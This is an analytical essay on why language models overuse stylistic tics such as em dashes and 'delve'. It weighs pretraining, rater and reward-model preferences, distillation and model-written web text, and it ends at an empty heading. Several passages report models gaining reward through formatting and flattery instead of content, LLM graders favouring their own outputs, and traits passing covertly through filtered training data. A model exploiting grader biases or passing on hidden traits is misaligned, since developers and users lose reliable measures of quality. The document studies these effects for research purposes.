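A base model can evidently overuse a famous tic without any preference training. Of the models compared, Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, overused "delve into" the most, at 178 times the rate in the Pile. That multiple is unreliable, because the phrase is so rare that the sample probably contains fewer than 20 examples, and because the phrase is seven times as common in Dolma as in the Pile. Llama 3.1's training data also runs to December 2023, late enough to include text written by ChatGPT.

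Mahapatra attributes such results to "context shift", which is the best version of the pretraining argument. Suppose essays make up 1% of a corpus and contain 10 em dashes per 1,000 words, while everything else contains 0.4. The corpus would average about 0.5, but a model that had learned it perfectly would use 10 when asked for an essay. Compared with the corpus average, the model would seem to overuse em dashes twentyfold, even though it was imitating the essays accurately.

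Mahapatra's own dash counts can't be used to test this. They imply that GPT-4o mini uses about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 tokens, while Freeburg counted 4.16 per 1,000 words for the same model. The difference between tokens and words is too small to explain that gap.

Sentence patterns are easier to trace. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, studied templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that the open model OLMo repeats. They found 75% of these templates in a 10-billion-token sample of its pretraining data, compared with only 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The templates were also among the more frequent sequences in that data. So OLMo didn't first pick up most of them in fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the templates are as common in OLMo's output as in its pretraining data. Some of the gap between the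 two percentages is also unsurprising, since a pattern common enough to count as a template is likely to be common elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues counted the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in five open model families before and after supervised fine-tuning. It was more frequent after fine-tuning in all five, but most of these open models, base or fine-tuned, still used it less often than the human reference texts did. The five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as those texts.

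### Availability and rate

Most of this evidence supports only the claim that pretraining makes a habit available to a model but doesn't determine how often the model uses it. Freeburg assumes that all twelve models learned from corpora full of Markdown, yet their em dash rates range from zero to more than ten per 1,000 words. In the count that Gruber quoted, ChatGPT used markedly fewer em dashes than any other writer in the study.

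Companies keep their pretraining corpora secret, so calling them "similar" is partly a guess. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it avoids that guess, because both share the same pretraining. The frequency of tics also changes in these comparisons. Post-training made the em dash rarer in Llama and made "not X, but Y" more common in all five model families Peng studied.

If pretraining text were the only source of em dashes, a model's rate of using them should change only when the text does. OpenAI's models went from heavy use in GPT-4.1 to very little in GPT-5.4. Anthropic's rate stayed high for several releases, then fell by at least 95% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A change in post-training seems more likely to explain these drops than a large enough change in both companies' pretraining text.

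The stronger claim, that pretraining sets the rate, would be true only if base models already overused the tic. If the base version of GPT-4.1 wrote about ten dashes per 1,000 words when continuing an essay, and the base version of GPT-5.4 wrote about one, then their pretraining corpora were not similar, and post-training preserved the difference. OpenAI could check this quickly.

Outside researchers could take an open model whose assistant version uses many em dashes, replace half the em dashes in its pretraining corpus with other punctuation, and repeat the pretraining with the same post-training afterward. If the assistant's em dash rate also halved, the pretraining text had set it. If the rate returned to its old level, post-training had set it. Replacing dashes only in old books, or only in Markdown files, would test whether the habit comes from the books, as Goedecke proposes, or from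 Markdown, as Freeburg proposes.

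## Preference judgements: human raters, reward models and automatic graders

In Juzek and Ward's first experiment, raters showed no clear preference for abstracts containing ChatGPT's overused words. But the experiment collected only 607 ratings, which would usually be too few to detect a slight preference, such as raters choosing those abstracts 52% of the time. Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, collected more than six times as many.

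### A preference of 52.4%

To find words that become more common after pretraining, Juzek and Ward first gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. A few words are on the list by accident. "Radar" is there because several abstracts discussed radar and only the assistant's continuations stayed on the subject.

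Each word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000, so "nuanced" scores 8.3 and "underscore" scores 2.8. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

To make pairs for people to compare, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama's assistant wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any that were too long or too short, or that contained one of the 21 words from their first study, since participants might recognise those words as signs of AI. From the remaining 8,710, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each original abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The word-rich versions scored 7.2 on average and the others 1.7, and their lengths were almost the same.

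One study recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in such countries. Participants compared two versions of a text and chose the one with more of the words that language models overuse in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it first appears. The main test gives a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce such a result, but it treats every rating as independent, even though 213 people gave about 19 ratings each, all on the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report its average of 52.4% as highly significant, but that test compares the average with zero rather than with 50%, an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the average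 is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

Participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. "Nuanced" alone adds more to a text's score than the average word-rich version scored in total, so it may account for most of the score difference within those pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants noticed the word and disliked it, as seems to have happened with "delve". If so, 54.5% may be a better guide to what raters liked before such words became notorious. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again with new data.

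The study has other limits:

- **One model family.** The word list comes from two versions of a single small Llama model.
- **Correlated features.** The word-rich versions may also differ in sentence structure or in other habits that people like. The researchers inspected the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind.
- **Exclusions.** They dropped 187 of the 400 participants, 158 of them for failing attention checks. Paid raters may skim too, and their careless choices may still end up in the training data.
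- **Training stages.** Llama's assistant version went through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference learning. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody had linked supervised fine-tuning to overused words. Since then, Peng and colleagues have found that it made "not X, but Y" more common in five model families.

### Measuring the shift in six model families

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. They used 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and needed no hand-picked words. From each continuation they took a passage of 50 tokens and recorded which words it contained. Let *H*, *B* and *I* be the shares of human, base-model and assistant passages that contain a given word. The Lexical Alignment Score for an assistant is *I* − *H*, or how much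 more often the word turns up in its passages than in human ones. The Triangulated Preference Shift estimates how much of that excess arose after pretraining:

min(*I* − *H*, *I* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*).

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the assistant's. The assistant's rate is 8 percentage points above the base model's, which is 2 points above the human rate, so the shift is 8 − 2 = 6 points. This estimate is conservative because *I* − *B* already excludes the base model's two-point excess, and the formula subtracts it again.

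Averaged over the six families, the share of passages containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the assistants than for humans, and 7.5 points of that gap arose after pretraining. For "crucial", 5.2 of the 5.3 points did. The assistants also overused "suggest", by 9.3 points, but the base models had already overused it by 9.6. Part of that may come from how the researchers generated text, because they always picked the most likely next token. If scientists write "suggest" in 40% of the places where it would fit and various other verbs in the rest, a model that always picks the most likely verb could write "suggest" every time.

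Across all words, the assistants were closer to human usage than their base models in five of the six families, but for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs they were further from it in four. Post-training seems to have made these models' word use more human-like overall, but their use of some words less so.

Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift can't isolate the effect of preference learning, because each assistant had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and colleagues suggest checking the results against OLMo's instruction and preference data, which are public. Researchers could also apply the formula to copies of a model saved before and after each training stage. The measure is also poor at detecting increases in the use of rare words. A word that spread from 0.1% of passages to 1% would become ten times as common but score less than one point.

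### "Delve" and African English

According to one popular explanation, language models overuse "delve" because AI companies hired raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, where the word is more common in formal English, and the raters rewarded what sounded natural to them. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* credits the idea to the journalist Alex Hern, who wrote about it in The Guardian in April 2024, and to a later article by Hesam Sheikh. It adds that Juzek and Ward's earlier check of national varieties of English did not confirm this explanation.

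*Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* accepts that raters' dialect explains why models overuse "delve", but tests whether it also explains the em dash. Goedecke counted 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, about a tenth of the rate he cites for English in general. The two figures come from different kinds of collection, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but they give no reason to think that raters' dialect led models to use so many em dashes.

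The explanation claims both that "delve" is more common in the raters' English and that raters reward familiar words. The word could be more common there without raters rewarding familiarity. Raters could also favour formal words that are no more common where they live. According to Goedecke, when the investor Paul Graham criticised "delve", many Nigerians and Indians replied that being willing to use elaborate language is part of knowing a language well.

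Juzek and Ward offer two explanations unrelated to dialect. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up an ordinary generational change in word use. Alternatively, raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. The second experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Showing the same pairs to raters of different ages in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago, with and without a time limit, would separate the possibilities.

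### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

An answer that wins 52.4% of the time therefore has a reward advantage of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096.

Training then raises the average reward but also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. It maximises

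average reward − β · KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β). The odds of the favoured version over the other therefore rise by a factor of e^(0.096/β). The table gives this factor for the three percentages in Juzek and Ward's experiment.

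| Word-rich version chosen | Reward gap | Change in odds at β = 0.1 | Change in odds at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% (pairs with "nuanced") | −0.136 | × 0.26 | × 0.001 |
| 52.4% (all pairs) | 0.096 | × 2.6 | × 120 |
| 54.5% (other pairs) | 0.180 | × 6.1 | × 8,300 |

Suppose a model writes the word-rich version 2% of the time before this training. Even if no rater notices the words, a 52.4% preference for that version would raise its share to 5% at β = 0.1 and 71% at β = 0.02.

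These figures are only an illustration. They assume that the reward model learns the raters' average preference exactly, that the two versions otherwise earn the same reward, that the model can already write both, and that training continues to the optimum. They also assume that the pairs are typical, although the researchers chose those with the widest gaps. The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, and developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish either.

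Real training usually stops before the optimum, which weakens the effect, but repeated training can strengthen it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.1 in one method and trained in several rounds, measuring each round's penalty from the latest model instead of the original. Under the assumptions above, three such rounds would multiply the odds by 2.6³, or about 18.

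Larger differences in quality still affect the reward far more. If raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, the reward gap is 1.39, about 14 times the gap for word-rich abstracts. But "underscores" and "shows" are usually equally correct, and when nothing else separates two wordings, even a very slight preference can decide which one the model learns to use.

### What reward models favour

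A past preference could explain where a tic came from, but graders currently reward the tic only if they score an answer lower when someone replaces it and changes nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tested formatting this way. They removed a given feature from answers that had it and asked several graders to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. A grader with no preference would choose the version with the feature half the time.

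| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 60% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 29% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 31% |

All five graders favoured bold type, but their preference for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. Two companies that trained similar base models with different graders could therefore end up with models that have opposite habits. That might help explain why Llama models used no em dashes while GPT-4.1 used so many, although these tests did not cover dashes. Correcting some of a grader's biases can also strengthen others. When developers retrained FsfairX to remove several other biases, the resulting model, OffsetBias, preferred lists 84% of the time, up from 69%.

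A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained lists from a training set, then added a few in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one didn't. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. For bold type, the same share of added data raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs favoured the format every time, whereas real raters disagree, so an ordinary slight preference would need more data to have the same effect. Still, one unusual batch of comparisons could be enough to give a model a formatting habit.

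The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B models with these reward models, and the formats became more common in the Llama models' answers. The effect was stronger when the model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed set of answers. The first method produced about as much of the favoured formatting with 20,000 prompts as the second did with 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that formatting is an easy way to gain reward because a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

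*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how graders and people judged answers that varied in length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the graders disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

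Reward models favoured jargon much more than people did when two versions of an answer differed in little else. In the data used to train these models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, close to the 54.5% in Juzek and Ward's pairs without "nuanced". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it more. The original raters may also have been responding to something that often accompanies jargon, such as detail or expertise.

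If so, the reward model has turned linkage into a direct reward. Raters valued the detail, and jargon happened to come with it, but the reward model trained on their choices learned to reward jargon itself, even in answers without the detail. A stylistic tic could acquire a reward in the same way even if no rater ever liked it. The formula above would then be too cautious, since it assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preferences without exaggerating them.

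Developers can correct some preferences once they know about them. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery. Their scores on a standard benchmark barely changed. Zhang and colleagues instead removed every pair containing bold type or lists, but they lost 57% of their data and got a worse reward model.

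The two studies show that graders can reward style for its own sake, which makes it plausible that some tics are still rewarded. But neither study tested em dashes, "delve" or "not X, but Y", and the reward models they examined are small open ones from around 2024. For commercial models, the most direct evidence is OpenAI's finding that one reward had favoured creature words.

### Graders that prefer text like their own

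Companies also use ordinary language models as graders by asking them which of two answers is better. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders, the models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Such graders may also favour answers that resemble their own. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models recognise their own answers and rate them more highly. They suspect a similar effect in one of their own tests, which ranked eight models using a reward model they had corrected for bold type and lists. A small Llama model still ranked above a version of GPT-4. The reward model was built on Llama, and they think it probably favoured answers from its own family.

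One possible reason is that text in a familiar style is more predictable to a model. In Juzek and Ward's first study, ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to Llama 2's chat version than human ones were. If graders give higher scores to predictable text, they will tend to reward the phrases that models already overuse. A company that grades this year's answers with last year's model could then pass on a tic without reusing the old model's text or weights, and the tic would seem to return on its own in each release.

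Nobody has shown that this happens with a particular tic, and in Graphite's test for mannered prose, Claude Opus 5 gave its own articles the worst score. That may be because it was asked to look for a specific fault. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a dataset where GPT-4 had scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Preferred and rejected answers differed less in formatting there than they did in datasets based on a single overall judgement. A grader that dislikes a tic when asked about it may still reward it when asked only which answer is better.

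### Style control on leaderboards

Public leaderboards give companies another reason to please people who compare answers quickly. Goedecke's guesses about why ChatGPT's prose was so mannered include a deliberate attempt to do well on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), raters who like punchy answers, and staff who can't tell good style from bad.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang published a way of correcting Arena's rankings for style. The usual method gives each model a strength and estimates these from the votes. Their version adds terms for differences in length and formatting:

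P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b* + *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + …),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, each *x* is a difference in one style feature, and each *γ* measures how much voters favour that feature. A model then gains less credit for winning votes with longer answers or more bold type.

These corrections can change a ranking noticeably. When Zhang and colleagues switched from an ordinary reward model to their corrected one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places among the eight models and Llama 3 70B fell three. But a correction covers only the features on its list, so an unlisted tic can still win votes. It also leaves the votes unchanged, so a company that trains on them will still teach its model the voters' taste in style.

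The same equation could show whether voters still reward a tic. Arena has already counted em dashes in some chat replies, so it could add the difference in dash count between two answers as another *x*. A positive *γ* would mean that answers with more dashes win more often than expected from their length, their formatting and the model that wrote them. Dashes might still accompany something else that voters like, such as a lively tone, so comparing versions of the same answer edited to differ only in dashes would give stronger evidence.

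### Altman's explanation for the em dash

Sam Altman has said that OpenAI increased em dashes because people liked them. Freeburg attributes this statement to a 2024 post on X, but Altman also said it on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in July 2025. In the recording, which 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* includes, Altman says that a team at OpenAI decides what the model's personality should be like, and that many users like em dashes, "so we added more em dashes". He adds that there are now too many and that OpenAI should fix this.

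If this is accurate, ChatGPT came to use em dashes because staff selected for them, acting on users' preferences. The later history is consistent with this, since the company wanted fewer dashes and by early 2026 GPT-5.4 used very few. A habit that models regenerate regardless of incentives would have been harder to remove.

However, Altman doesn't explain how OpenAI knew that users liked dashes, which models it changed or how it added more dashes. Staff might have edited example answers, or they might have noticed that a reward model favoured dashes and left it alone. His remark was a casual answer to a comedian's question, and 99% Invisible doubts that it is the whole story. It also doesn't explain why models from Anthropic and DeepSeek used many dashes, unless their users had the same taste or the models learned from ChatGPT's output.

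Some proposals about why people might like dashes are hard to assess. Freeburg argues that raters are often technical people who find prose with many dashes precise and well organised, but offers no data on raters. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke considers whether people like dashes because they sound conversational, but admits he doesn't know how anyone could prove or disprove it.

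To test whether people prefer the dashes, researchers could take answers that contain them, replace each dash with a comma, colon or full stop, and ask people to choose between the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as slight as 52.4%, they would need about 3,400 independent ratings. A reward model would be much easier to test because it gives each version a numerical score, so researchers can measure the difference directly. Companies could run this test on their own reward models in an afternoon.

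### Complainers, raters and other users

Raters may reward a habit that many readers complain about because the raters and the critics are different people. Juzek and Ward point out that criticism of "delve" came mainly from richer countries, while many raters live in poorer ones. Juzek and colleagues add that training may be working as intended, with models learning the preferences of the people who supplied the data, even if those preferences differ from what users expect.

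Ordinary users may differ from complainers too. Suppose a tenth of users dislike a tic so much that they choose the answer containing it only 20% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 56% of the time. Overall, the answer with the tic wins 52.4% of comparisons, as in Juzek and Ward's experiment. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour the tic, because each vote records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. The minority who dislike it could still post many complaints.

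This explains how a tic could draw both complaints and rewards, but doesn't show that any particular tic does. Raters' tastes also change. The reactions to "delve" and "nuanced" suggest that paid raters can learn to dislike the same words as everyone else. If new raters reject a word, a company that keeps collecting comparisons should stop rewarding it without any special effort, but one that reuses old comparisons or an old reward model may go on rewarding it for years.

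The other explanation is that people tire of a habit only after seeing it in hundreds of answers, which doesn't require different groups. OpenAI could probably distinguish the two explanations with data it already has. Some ChatGPT users have banned em dashes in their custom instructions, and some of them will have compared pairs of answers before doing so. If they were already voting against dashes, they differ from other users, and the company could give more weight to people like them when it collects comparisons. If they voted like everyone else, single comparisons don't capture the annoyance, and raters would need to read many answers from the same model before judging its style.

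## Text written by earlier models as a source

A new model can pick up a habit by imitating text that an older model wrote, even if no rater or reward model favours the habit. Such text enters training in three ways.

**Reuse.** A developer trains its next model on its current model's answers, as OpenAI did with rollouts containing "goblin".

In **distillation**, the developer trains on answers from someone else's model, usually by sending prompts to a commercial service and saving the replies. One example is OLMo 2, an open model whose fine-tuning used answers from GPT-4o (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*). Providers now forbid customers to train competing models this way and have reported attempts to do it.

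People publish web pages that a model wrote or edited. Crawlers collect these pages, and the ones that pass a developer's filters become pretraining text for a later model, perhaps at another company.

When developers reuse an earlier model's answers or distill from it, the new model may learn from a large set of answers that all share one style. Model-written text on the web is mixed with human text, which dilutes any stylistic habits.

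### What a student learns from its teacher

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far distillation transfers style. They trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written an answer, then fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

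If two models write equally many answers, the best possible classifier is right with probability

½ + *D*/2,

where *D* is 0 if the models' answers have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. An accuracy of 96.5% therefore means that *D* was at least 0.93, and 59.8% means that it was at least 0.20. These are minimum values, because a better classifier might have found further differences.

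In the reverse test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. The classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. After this kind of training, a model's style evidently depends much more on whose answers it imitated than on the base model it started from.

The classifier uses everything in an answer, so these figures don't show whether a particular tic carried over at its full rate. Word choice seems to matter most for the classification. In tests on commercial chatbots, Sun and colleagues removed all punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, and a classifier still picked the right model out of five 88.9% of the time.

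A student model's style still differs from its teacher's, however. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested three published pairs with a classifier, which told student from teacher 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. It told Llama 3.1 8B from the larger Llama 3.1 70B only 61% of the time, so two sizes of the same model can resemble each other more than a student resembles its teacher. Each student was smaller than its teacher and may have had other training since, which could account for much of the difference.

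Jang and colleagues studied how long a teacher model's influence lasts. Their method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, so it measures sentence patterns rather than vocabulary. They applied it to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and to twelve models that other groups had developed from those two. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training, with no further answers from R1. On all four sets of prompts, the researchers identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models, and never as the teacher of the two original base models before distillation.

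In each of thirteen public training histories studied, which involved five teachers, the student moved closer to its teacher's sentence patterns during distillation and was still closer than at the start at every later checkpoint.

Nothing suggests that the later training rewarded these patterns. If it had, the twelve models should have grown steadily more like R1, but only seven were closer to R1 than the distilled models they came from on one set of mathematics prompts, and only three on another. Rewards for correct answers probably did little to reinforce or remove the patterns, so they stayed. Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, could make the earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tested.

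These results should apply when a company trains a new model on its old model's answers, because the training is of the same kind. But the studies used small open models, and none of them tested that case.

### Transfer through unrelated text

Filtering can stop a habit from spreading only if the habit is visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that a habit may spread even when it isn't visible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies containing anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

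Cloud and colleagues did not see this effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. If it applied to style, it would therefore matter mostly when a company trains a new model on text from its own older models, which may share a base model with the new one. It could hardly explain how a tic spreads from one company's models to another's.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even when the models match. It appeared when they trained an adapter of moderate size but disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

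Neither paper reports experiments on stylistic tics. A developer who deletes every answer containing an em dash might still pass on a slight tendency to use them, but this evidence suggests that answers containing em dashes are a far more likely source of the habit. Some uncertainty remains because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service updates the models.

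### How far model style has spread on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for pretraining, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

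Model-written text is less common on the sites that others link to most. It appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central group of sites, such as Wikimedia and WordPress.org, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central group, which includes small-business and personal sites. A developer who favours well-linked sites when collecting training data would therefore collect less model-written text.

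Unlike the detectors, Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* helps show which habits have spread. Pew counted four features in 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, all published after ChatGPT's release. "AI vocabulary" is a list of 27 words and phrases that includes "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry", and "negative parallelism" means constructions like "not X, but Y". The table gives six-month averages per 1,000 words.

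| Feature | January 2023 | July 2023 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Oxford commas | 3.40 | 4.26 | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| AI vocabulary | 1.19 | 2.14 | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The vocabulary and the contrasts became more common early, while em dashes did not clearly increase until 2025. This is consistent with the models of the time, since ChatGPT was overusing words such as "delves" before OpenAI's models began using em dashes often.

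The vocabulary in the first column almost doubled within six months, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that model text was spreading across the web as a whole by only a few percentage points a year. Newly published pages probably contained more model text, but the mix of pages in the sample may also have changed. Pew's figures include no baseline from before ChatGPT to help separate these explanations.

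Two preregistered studies track em dash use in collections with such a baseline. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined the discussion sections of 69,632 papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review. The share with at least one em dash was 4.23% before ChatGPT's release and 11.58% afterwards. It stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Acknowledgements and data statements showed almost no increase, so a change in the site's software is an unlikely cause. A test using a false cut-off date of June 2021 also found no increase, which indicates that dashes weren't already becoming more common.

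The other study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), covers 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. It counts dashes without spaces around them, a form that Associated Press news style doesn't use. The releases had 0.10 to 0.12 of these dashes per 1,000 characters in each year from 2021 to 2024, and 0.217 in 2025. At six characters to a word, the rate rose from about 0.6 or 0.7 per 1,000 words to 1.3. It also nearly doubled in the 224 offices that published releases every year, so new members of Congress don't explain the change.

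Czuma treats the Congress result as exploratory because the software failed to remove the standard opening line, which contains a dash, from about 5% of releases, above the preregistered limit of 2%. This failure probably matters little, since leaving out the first 120 characters of every release barely changed the result. A more serious problem is that many offices may have hired new staff after the 2024 election.

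### Why the web dilutes a habit

The earlier formula for published text also applies to the web. If people use a tic at rate *h*, models use it at rate *m*, and models write a share *s* of the text, which nobody edits, then a base model that learned this mixture perfectly would exceed the human rate by *s*(*m* − *h*). Each round of publishing and pretraining therefore multiplies the excess by *s*. For example, if people write one em dash per 1,000 words, models write nine and *s* is 0.24, the next base model would write 2.9. If that model's text then replaced the older model text on the web, its successor would write 1.5, and the one after that 1.1. At this share, the web alone can't sustain a tic at its old rate. In supervised fine-tuning, however, *s* can be close to 1, in which case almost all of the excess persists.

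The calculation assumes that a model averages over all its training text. It may instead learn that different kinds of text have different styles, as with Mahapatra's "context shift". Pages written by chatbots share many features besides the dashes, and some reproduce whole conversations with a chatbot. A base model trained on such pages may write in that style, with nearly all of its tics, when given a prompt laid out like a chatbot conversation. Even a small share of model text would then be enough to pass on the tics. Giving the same chatbot-style prompt to base models trained before and after 2022 would show how much this matters.

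### Use, imitation and filtering

A dash in a press release may come from a model or from a person who has picked up the habit from models. The timing doesn't show which, because people could only imitate models that were already in use. Czuma's studies don't identify which documents a model helped to write.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised model-written drafts to match their own style, but removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes. This gives a rough value of 0.23 for *e* in the earlier formula for published text, where *e* is the share of a tic's uses that authors edit out. People who aren't trying to sound like themselves may well remove fewer.

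Most keyboards have no em dash key, as Czuma points out, which also makes direct use of a model a more likely explanation for dashes than imitation. Someone imitating the habit has to make an effort to type a dash or rely on autocorrect, while saying or typing "crucial" takes no extra effort.

Changes in vocabulary are harder to interpret. In *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) checked whether overused words in PubMed abstracts had replaced their synonyms. In most cases the synonyms became more common too. "Crucial" rose along with several words of similar meaning, although "important" declined. A writer who had picked up the word "crucial" would probably use it in place of "essential", so the pattern fits models drafting or revising whole passages somewhat better than it fits writers adopting individual words. But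 Galpin and colleagues acknowledge that even attributing these changes to language models is an assumption.

Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people imitate models, since people rarely read model-written text aloud in conversation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people have begun to adopt models' patterns in speech.

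A developer who could filter out every model-written page would stop the direct transfer of a tic, but would keep the pages by people who had adopted it. Those pages are human text, so they raise *h*.

It is unclear whether developers remove many model-written pages. Visokay and colleagues measured what the archive contains before any company filters it. Developers could use detectors to filter pages, but the detectors' error rates vary with the language, length and type of site, so strict filtering would also discard some human writing.

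Some developers add model-written text to training data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests ways to have models rewrite web pages into better training material, such as tutorials. One setting produced about 10.5 million documents. The paper includes an audit of the results for overlap with benchmark questions, but that kind of check would not catch a stylistic tic. Rewriting also avoids the dilution described above, because it can give the model's style to pages that people wrote.

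### What happens when models rewrite text repeatedly

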